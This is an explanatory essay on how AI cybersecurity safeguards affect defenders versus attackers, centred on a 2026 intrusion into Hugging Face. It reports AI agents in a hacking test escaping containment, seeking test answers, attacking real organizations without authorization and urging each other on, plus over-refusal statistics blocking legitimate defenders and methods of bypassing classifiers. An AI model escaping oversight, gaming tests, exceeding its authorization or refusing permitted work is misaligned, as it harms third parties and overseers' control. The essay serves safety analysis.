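# When AI safeguards restrict defenders more than attackers

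## Which users can an AI safeguard reach?

In July 2026, AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out long series of actions on its own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team asked leading commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

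An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from doing harm or helping someone else do it. Examples include training models to refuse dangerous requests, screening traffic with separate software, checking and banning accounts, writing terms of use, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Most of these measures act only on people who use the developer's own service and follow its rules. Attackers can often go elsewhere, while the model may refuse to help defenders who follow the rules, so a safeguard can restrict defenders more than attackers. Whether it is merely weak or leaves the world less safe depends a good deal on whom it reaches.

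### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the provider can screen those requests, log them and cut off anyone who misuses the service. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes several arrangements in between, such as hosted models that customers may retrain for their own needs.

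The important boundary for safeguards is whether the public can download the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that a developer can update filters, revoke access or shut the system down only if the model is hosted rather than publicly downloadable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people already had copies.

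Open-weight models are also good enough to be useful alternatives to hosted ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on hacking tasks in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind. An attacker whom the best hosted models refuse can therefore still use a model that is only some months less advanced. A model that a refused user turns to instead is called a substitute model. Defenders use substitute models too. Hugging Face's team, for example, finished its analysis on an open-weight model.

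### What each safeguard covers

Trained refusals are stored in a model's weights, so every copy of the model comes with them. But AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and its testers found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models barely hindered them. A misuser doesn't even have to do this work, because people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues report. Running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a single altered copy can serve many users.

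Users can't remove the refusals from a hosted model, but whether it refuses depends heavily on how a request is worded. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes two requests for identical actions that differed only in the user's stated purpose. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Such refusals stop attackers who are candid or careless about their purpose.

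This is one reason providers add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A classifier runs separately from the model on the provider's computers, so it covers everyone who sends requests through that provider and nobody else. Developers can publish such filters alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off.

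Classifiers have to cope with dual use: the same knowledge or task often serves attackers and defenders alike. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four classes:

- **Prohibited use** includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. Anthropic intends to block all of it, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on the list.
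- **High-risk dual use** includes developing working exploits for software flaws and penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its own systems. Anthropic blocks this too, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests and still blocks a large fraction.
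- **Benign use** includes installing security patches, analyzing logs and responding to incidents.

What separates legitimate from harmful work in the second class is who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request seldom settles either. Even the fourth class is not safe from blocking. By Anthropic's list, the Hugging Face team's log analysis was benign. (Hugging Face did not name the providers whose safeguards blocked it.)

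Some of this blocking is deliberate. A provider can tune a classifier to catch more harmful requests if it accepts blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose, and says that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A legitimate request that a safeguard refuses, or passes to a weaker model, is a false block. Fable 5's blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

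In a June 2026 episode, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. For this task, then, Fable 5's users lost help that an attacker could get from another model. Anthropic argues that most bypasses are narrow, and that with a wide safety margin, a narrow bypass reaches only routine work and not the abilities that other models lack. That argument is reasonable where such abilities exist, but the classifier still interrupts programmers who are only debugging.

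Account checks and bans apply to the user instead of the request. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. The totals are hard to interpret because they cover every kind of breach. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported country among the grounds for a ban. The totals also don't show how many banned users continued with another company's model.

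Identity checks could in principle separate defenders from attackers better than analyzing their requests ever could. Anthropic began asking some users for government identity documents in April 2026, but such checks are still crude. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

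Terms of use mostly restrict users who intend to follow them. A bank or hospital that breaks a provider's rules risks losing its contract and perhaps being sued, but a criminal group that is already breaking the law is less likely to be deterred by those risks. The provider of a hosted model can at least monitor for violations and ban the users responsible. Developers of open-weight models can attach licence conditions, but they generally cannot see who breaks them.

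Removing dangerous material from the training data is the only safeguard here that limits what a model knows, rather than what it is willing or allowed to do, so it still works after someone downloads the model and strips out its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models to make them resist later tampering. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The models could still use dangerous knowledge that a user supplied in the prompt, which leaves a gap for people who already have the material and want help applying it. A capable attacker could also train the knowledge back in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the effort this takes as reasonable for a developer but still quite high for an adversary.

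Cybersecurity is a harder case for this method than biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skill, since defensive skill is so closely entwined with it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot has since tried this, cutting hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Everyone who downloads the model, including defenders, gets the same reduced version.

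### Four groups

It helps to sort those whom a safeguard might restrain by what they would do when it gets in their way.

Legitimate users mostly accept a refusal or lose time finding another tool. Defenders are the legitimate users most likely to be refused, because their daily work involves the attack code, stolen passwords and descriptions of break-ins that classifiers are built to detect.

Casual misusers want to do something harmful but have little skill or patience, so small obstacles often deter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models. It also finds that taking a model off the main download sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though copies remain in circulation.

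Determined attackers with alternatives include organized criminals and state hacking units. They can run their own models, hold accounts with several providers, or do without AI for part of the job. They differ from casual misusers only by degree. Zhang proposes rating attackers on six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker may have plenty of one and little of the others, and a safeguard that delays attackers by a week will stop some of them and only inconvenience the rest.

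Self-directed systems are AI agents that take harmful actions no person asked for. One example is the agents that entered Hugging Face, which were OpenAI's own models looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". There was no malicious customer to refuse or ban, and OpenAI (2026) explains that it ran the models without the classifiers used on its public products because it wanted to measure their full capability. Outside testers also do this. AISI disabled the cyber classifiers during a separate evaluation in which, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models also caused an incident on the public internet. The main restraints on a system in that position are the isolation of the computers it runs on and somebody watching what it does.

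The table shows which safeguards reach which groups of users. The entries are rough and assume that a determined attacker can get access to at least one capable open-weight model.

| Safeguard | Legitimate users | Casual misusers | Determined attackers with alternatives | Self-directed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, with false blocks | Often | Weakly; removable from open weights | Partly, unless testers reduce them |
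| Classifiers on a hosted model | Yes, with false blocks | Yes, while they stay on that service | Only while they stay on that service | Only if switched on |
| Account checks and bans | Yes | Yes, at that provider | Only at that provider | No, when the developer runs the system itself |
| Terms of use | Yes | Little | No | No |
| Removal of training data | Yes; they lose the knowledge too | Yes | Partly; costly to restore | Yes, for whatever the model never learned |

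### Three different claims

Critics of a safeguard tend to conflate three claims: that it misses some attackers, that it moves them elsewhere, and that it raises total risk. Criminologists call the second effect displacement, which means that harmful activity shifts to another target, place, time or tool after someone protects the first. Total risk is the expected harm from all sources once everyone has adjusted.

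A safeguard can miss some attackers and displace others while still reducing total risk. Suppose 100 people want to use a hosted model for attacks. A safeguard misses 30 of them and stops 70, of whom 40 give up and 30 switch to a substitute model. That leaves 60 attackers instead of 100, half of them using a model they like less. The safeguard would raise total risk, and the world would be safer without it, only if something else got worse by more than this improvement. The most likely candidate is defense. If the safeguard refuses defenders so often that 60 attackers do more damage than 100 would have done without it, it does harm on balance.

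In the Hugging Face case, a safeguard blocked a defender while the attacking system ran without comparable limits. The case doesn't show how many other attackers the same safeguard stopped that month. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

A safeguard's effect depends on what people could do anyway, which changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses of its safeguards gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it had let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could. The same bypass would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, blocking an ability provides less protection as substitute models acquire it, while the block continues to hinder legitimate users.

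This reasoning can go wrong when many developers follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a similar idea, marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It warns that small additions, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large increase. If every developer drops a safeguard because some rival's model already lacks it, each may be right that its own contribution is small, but together they will have created the baseline they used to justify dropping it.

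## What did the Hugging Face intrusion show?

The Hugging Face intrusion is a well-documented case of safeguards hindering a defender. It is much weaker evidence about attackers getting around safeguards, because the attack came from an OpenAI test that deliberately ran with safeguards switched off. Early commentators could not have known this, since Hugging Face published its first account on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI did not reveal its models' part in the attack until July 21.

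### The defenders' side

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with software that uses a language model to pick out the security alerts worth attention. It could have reacted sooner, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the alerts did not get the priority they should have had, so nobody saw the attack as a whole while it was under way.

The team then had to work out what the attacker had done. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's July 27 technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 attacker actions. Most of them failed, so the team needed to find the ones that had worked, list the passwords and keys that the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This was impractical by hand, so the team gave the log to AI agents. Hugging Face says the agents finished in hours what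 would usually take days.

The team had first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests. The July 27 timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the models "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

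Some of the refusals may have been correct applications of Anthropic's policy rather than mistakes. The company's published list counts log analysis as benign, but taking apart a working exploit is closer to the dual-use work it blocks on purpose. Either way, the team was refused help with legitimate work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. Z.ai had released the model only in mid-June, and Fortune (2026) cites a report that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the attack had come in May, the team would have had to use an older, probably weaker model.

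Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Some security teams would want this even if hosted models never refused their requests. To avoid refusals and keep data in-house, Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. The company also sent feedback to the providers, but did not want its experience read as an argument against their safeguards.

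### The attackers' side

On July 16, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both explanations involved a person deliberately misusing a model, and both turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, carried out some of it. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might host.

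Impossible or nearly impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause of the intrusion. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. In many cases the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

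The intruders ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

The sequence of events matters for judging the case, so here are the main dates. Most come from OpenAI's technical report.

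| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service. It makes repairs and resumes testing. |
| July 9 | The earliest attacker action in Hugging Face's timeline takes place. |
| July 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
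| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affects OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement. |
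| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

In late May, before the June alert, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

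### Why a usage policy could not bind the attacker

A usage policy works only if the customer has something to lose by breaking it, but here the provider and the customer were the same company. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so the company could have sincerely promised not to, and the agents would still have done it.

Developers can give a model rules through training and a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task. The agents' written reasoning contains traces of such rules. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued with it. Another hesitated until a different agent wrote "GO", which it treated as permission. Others declined, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't."

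Training evidently restrained some agents but not others. The agents shared what they found, and the ones that declined did not protect Hugging Face from the ones that continued. Restraining only some agents would be a decent result if each agent could do only a little harm by itself.

The law can put pressure on a developer where a usage policy can't. Schneier asked why the United States wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main anti-hacking law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Legal risk could make companies run tests more carefully, but it wouldn't restrain an agent that had already escaped.

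### Why developers switch safeguards off

If a model does badly on a hacking test with its safeguards on, its developer cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or refused to use it. The difference matters because someone who bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights gets the underlying skill. Developers also use these results to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this as their reason for testing models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

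Testers have good reason to turn off classifiers and refusals when measuring a model's underlying skill, but they can leave monitoring on. Before the incident, OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It did not run this software on the tests that led to the intrusion. A monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the models' scores.

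### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI tested several safeguards that had been missing. The results were favorable, but each needs some interpretation.

OpenAI says that its production classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. Because the test consists of attacking software, they would presumably have flagged the output whether or not the agents stayed inside the test environment. They would have stopped the intrusion by stopping the test. Hugging Face, as the defender, ran into safeguards that were similarly indiscriminate.

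A more informative experiment by OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. It compared a plain research setup with the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from one of OpenAI's products. The product's prompt and harness could cut the rate by more than a factor of 100. If that result holds up, it's a large effect from an easy change that doesn't involve refusing outside users' requests.

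The company calls the experiments preliminary, though, and its report credits ChatGPT's harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, the company's coding tool, in another. The report also gives the ratio without the underlying rates. If, for example, 20% of runs had tried to compromise outside systems before and 0.2% did so afterwards, 10,000 runs would still include 20 attempts, and agents that share their discoveries may need only one success.

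OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before the first model takes them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged, so it is hard to know how much it would disrupt tests if it were always used.

The monitors of written reasoning that OpenAI had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved them at detecting this kind of behavior after seeing the incident, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the run continued after an alert.

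I expect the same models to be much safer inside OpenAI's products than they were in this test. The results support this, but they provide little evidence about deliberate attackers.

 None of the experiments involved a person trying to get past the safeguards.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real systems. These runs, the earliest from April, affected three organizations. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an AI security company that runs some of Anthropic's hacking tests.

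In each case, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. They did not have to break out of anything, and at first they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

The consequences were still serious. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

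The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way to rejecting it. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic sees some reason for optimism in this but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

A few days later, on July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test and contained the problem within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organizations without authorization. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical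 paper, which Willison (2026) quotes.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the institute had not explicitly told them what they must not do online.

| Tests | Safeguards that were absent | Internet access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers, production system prompts, auto-review, monitoring of written reasoning | Restricted; the agents got around the restrictions | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
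| Anthropic, with Irregular | Classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse | Open by mistake | Models broke into the systems of three organizations |
| AISI | Some cyber safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers | Open on purpose | Attempts failed, with no known harm |

Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents. Unlike OpenAI, it gives no test results to support this. The models in those incidents still had their safety training, so training alone was not enough to prevent the behavior.

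There may be more incidents of this kind. In September, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that researchers had connected further attacks to OpenAI's agents. Companies also run powerful models with fewer safeguards outside of tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and says the company is preparing security practices for them.

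The developers have chosen remedies quite different from the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The model can still attack its assigned target, so the test still measures its hacking ability. Anthropic also asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that each task is solvable, state what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen.

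OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level whenever it uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

These measures use developers' time and computing power, but they don't restrict security teams at other companies. Developers can therefore substantially reduce the risk from self-directed systems inside a laboratory without hindering defenders. The conflict between stopping attackers and helping defenders arises mainly with outside users, whose intentions a provider has to guess.

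### Attacks with a person behind them

Attacks by outside users were also increasing. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacking campaign that began on September 25 and used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker used both DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code and spent about $5,000, or roughly $50 per break-in.

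This case is a much better example of the attackers that safeguards on hosted models are supposed to stop. A person with a harmful purpose did at least part of the work through a provider that could have refused it or closed the account. The hacker may also have used one model for tasks that the other refused, but the reported facts don't show whether this happened.

In October, attackers broke into OpenCode, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Its founder, Dax Raad, wrote on October 18 that an AI model had been "non-stop trying to attack our systems for the past 48 hours". The breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode Console, the company's online platform, and some lost as much as $1,700.

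Forlini likens OpenCode's experience to that of Hugging Face, where a hosted model refused to help and the defenders turned to an open-weight one. OpenCode is therefore a second reported case of the pattern, but it is poorly documented. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenCode had not explained how the attackers got in or how far they had misused what they took. Without that information, nobody can tell what difference faster help from a hosted model would have made.

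The attackers' purpose is also disputed. OpenCode connected the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack", an effort to collect a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Skeptics replied that it looked like an ordinary break-in and that nobody had shown that distillation took place.

The case reveals a weakness in account checks. Some users had stored API keys in Console. These keys let software use a hosted model and charge the use to an account. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, warned that the breach may have exposed keys for all three companies' models. Anyone using a stolen key looks to the provider like the legitimate customer. A classifier would still screen the thief's requests, but any identity check would have been done on the customer, who would also bear the effects of a ban.

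### How much the Hugging Face case can support

The Hugging Face case is weak support for the argument that safeguards help attackers because attackers ignore them while defenders obey them. First, nobody in this case had been refused by a hosted model and then gone to find another. The security company Sophos describes the incident as "more of a containment story than an attacker story", which seems right.

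The safeguards on the two sides also belonged to different companies. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the defenders, while OpenAI had switched off its own for the test. Anthropic could have loosened its classifiers to give Hugging Face better help without affecting the attack, and OpenAI could have kept more safeguards on, which might have prevented the attack, without changing Hugging Face's access to Claude. The case therefore doesn't show how much more attackers could do if a provider loosened its safeguards to help defenders, which is what a provider most needs to know.

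No one measured how long the refusals delayed the defense, but the delay can't have been more than a few days and may well have been only hours. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and by then it had already reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2.

It is also unclear whether the delay made the damage worse. Some press accounts say that GLM-5.2 helped to fend off the attack, but Hugging Face's account describes an analysis of what the attacker had already done. The last action in its timeline was on July 13. If most of the analysis came after that, the refusals slowed the investigation and the cleanup without giving the agents more time inside. Even then, a delay can be dangerous, because a company needs the analysis to know which stolen credentials to replace, and an attacker can use any that haven't been replaced to return.

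Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. Its business is hosting AI models, so it had the staff and machines to set up a large open-weight model during an emergency. A hospital or a small manufacturer would probably have found this much harder, and might have had to do without AI or pay someone else to help. The same refusals could harm defenders like these far more than they harmed Hugging Face, but a single incident can't show how often such defenders meet them.

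## How often do safeguards block legitimate security work?

Nobody has published the share of legitimate security requests that today's leading models block, so any estimate has to rely on related figures. Models from 2024 refused about one in eight requests from student defenders. In 2026, Anthropic's safeguards interrupted fewer than one in twenty Fable 5 sessions overall, but more than one in five attempts on two coding benchmarks.

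### Requests from a cyber defense competition

The student requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 of these requests, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Everyone asking was a defender in a sanctioned event, so every refusal blocked legitimate work.

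The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more by task than by model. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% of those about responding to incidents. They refused no requests about log analysis.

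The models were also 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained at least one of 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" or "payload". They refused 30.5% of those requests and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted the requests with a word list instead of comparing matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from differences in what the students asked for.

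The words also explain fewer refusals than the ratio suggests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of them, and that seven in eight refusals were of requests with none. The researchers also tried to predict which requests would be refused, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether a request contained a listed word or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently reacting to the overall subject of a request, which is a problem for defenders because their work is about attacks.

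The refusal counts are rough because the researchers made them automatically, by searching the answers for phrases such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might also contain. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with 50% in the automatic count. They conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this may not hold for the full dataset. Their agreement figures imply that the automatic count wrongly flagged 35 answers in the sample and missed 5 refusals. Unflagged answers were much more common in the full dataset, so missed refusals could offset much of the overcount there. The overall rate may be about right even if the rate for malware analysis is too high.

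The models' age is a bigger limitation. Anthropic notes in its launch post for Fable 5 that even Opus 4.6, a much later model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no blocking cyber safeguards. The Claude result therefore reflects trained refusals and can't show how often 2026 classifiers block defenders. The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the students' defense. Its methods section mentions comparing teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, but the paper gives no result.

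### What a claim of authorization is worth

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the blue team (the defending side) or taking part in a competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues had these claims removed and kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

The second comparison is better than the first because the tasks stayed the same, but it still lacks a control. Models often answer differently when they get the same request twice, so some refused requests might have succeeded if resent unchanged. The researchers also defined authorization signals generously, counting phrases like "our network". Their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a sensitive word and an authorization signal, seems to rest on only about ten requests.

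Irregular's comparison, in which changing the stated purpose turned refusal into compliance, conflicts with this much less than it first appears to. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the refused request began with an openly malicious purpose. With a different opening the models complied, although experts judged that the requested actions would carry out core steps of stealing credentials and that legitimate users would seldom ask for them. This is one example and not a rate, but it shows that relying on attackers to state their intent gives little protection.

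Both results make sense given who would make each statement. Hardly anyone falsely claims to be a criminal, so a model can take a confession at face value, but anyone can claim to be authorized. Suppose one in 100 people who ask for a certain kind of help is an attacker. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to claim authorization, one in 100 of those who claim it is still an attacker. If attackers are three times as likely to claim it, the share rises to almost three in 100, and a model is right to become more suspicious.

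All the students were defenders, so their requests can't show whether the models' suspicion was justified. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from attackers who falsely claim to be security researchers. They argue that models should take authorization into account because real security teams have explicit permissions that someone can audit. However, a user's statement in a chat can't be audited the way a signed contract can.

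Developers may not want models to be more trusting of users who say their work is authorized. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and treats this as a weakness. It also suggests that the students' experience with 2024 models may not apply to newer ones.

Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content rather than its stated purpose. They rate it on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful that attack could be, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help defense, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. A provider can then decide which combinations to allow. Such a policy would treat identical requests consistently, but it couldn't distinguish a penetration tester from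 an intruder who asks for the same thing. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging requests one at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests.

### What Fable 5 blocks on purpose

Anthropic's four classes of cyber use for Fable 5 also depend mainly on content. The table adds examples that matter for counting false blocks.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware; hiding from security software; moving stolen data out | Block all |
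| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; bug bounties; building exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Incident response; log analysis; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; some false blocks expected |

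Malware analysis and incident response are benign under this list, but debugging malware is prohibited. A request to debug malware can contain the same code as a request to analyze it, so a classifier has to infer the difference from a few surrounding words.

The classes also affect what counts as an error. A penetration tester with a client's permission is doing legitimate work, so blocking the tester is an error. Anthropic defines false positives more narrowly, as blocks on uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". Fable 5's refusals of the tester wouldn't count toward that false-positive rate. A provider could report very few false positives even if its model were of little use to much of the security profession.

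Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains how the screening works. A small detector first examines the model's internal activity on all traffic. It passes conversations that look suspicious to a second AI model, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, including attacks generated by its automated testers.

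The safety margin determines how suspicious a request has to look before the system blocks it. If a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 80, it stops obvious attacks but misses many disguised ones. If Anthropic lowers the threshold to 40, the classifier catches more disguised attacks but also blocks a lot of ordinary debugging. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while better training can reduce both because it improves the scores.

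Trained refusals can involve a similar tradeoff. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

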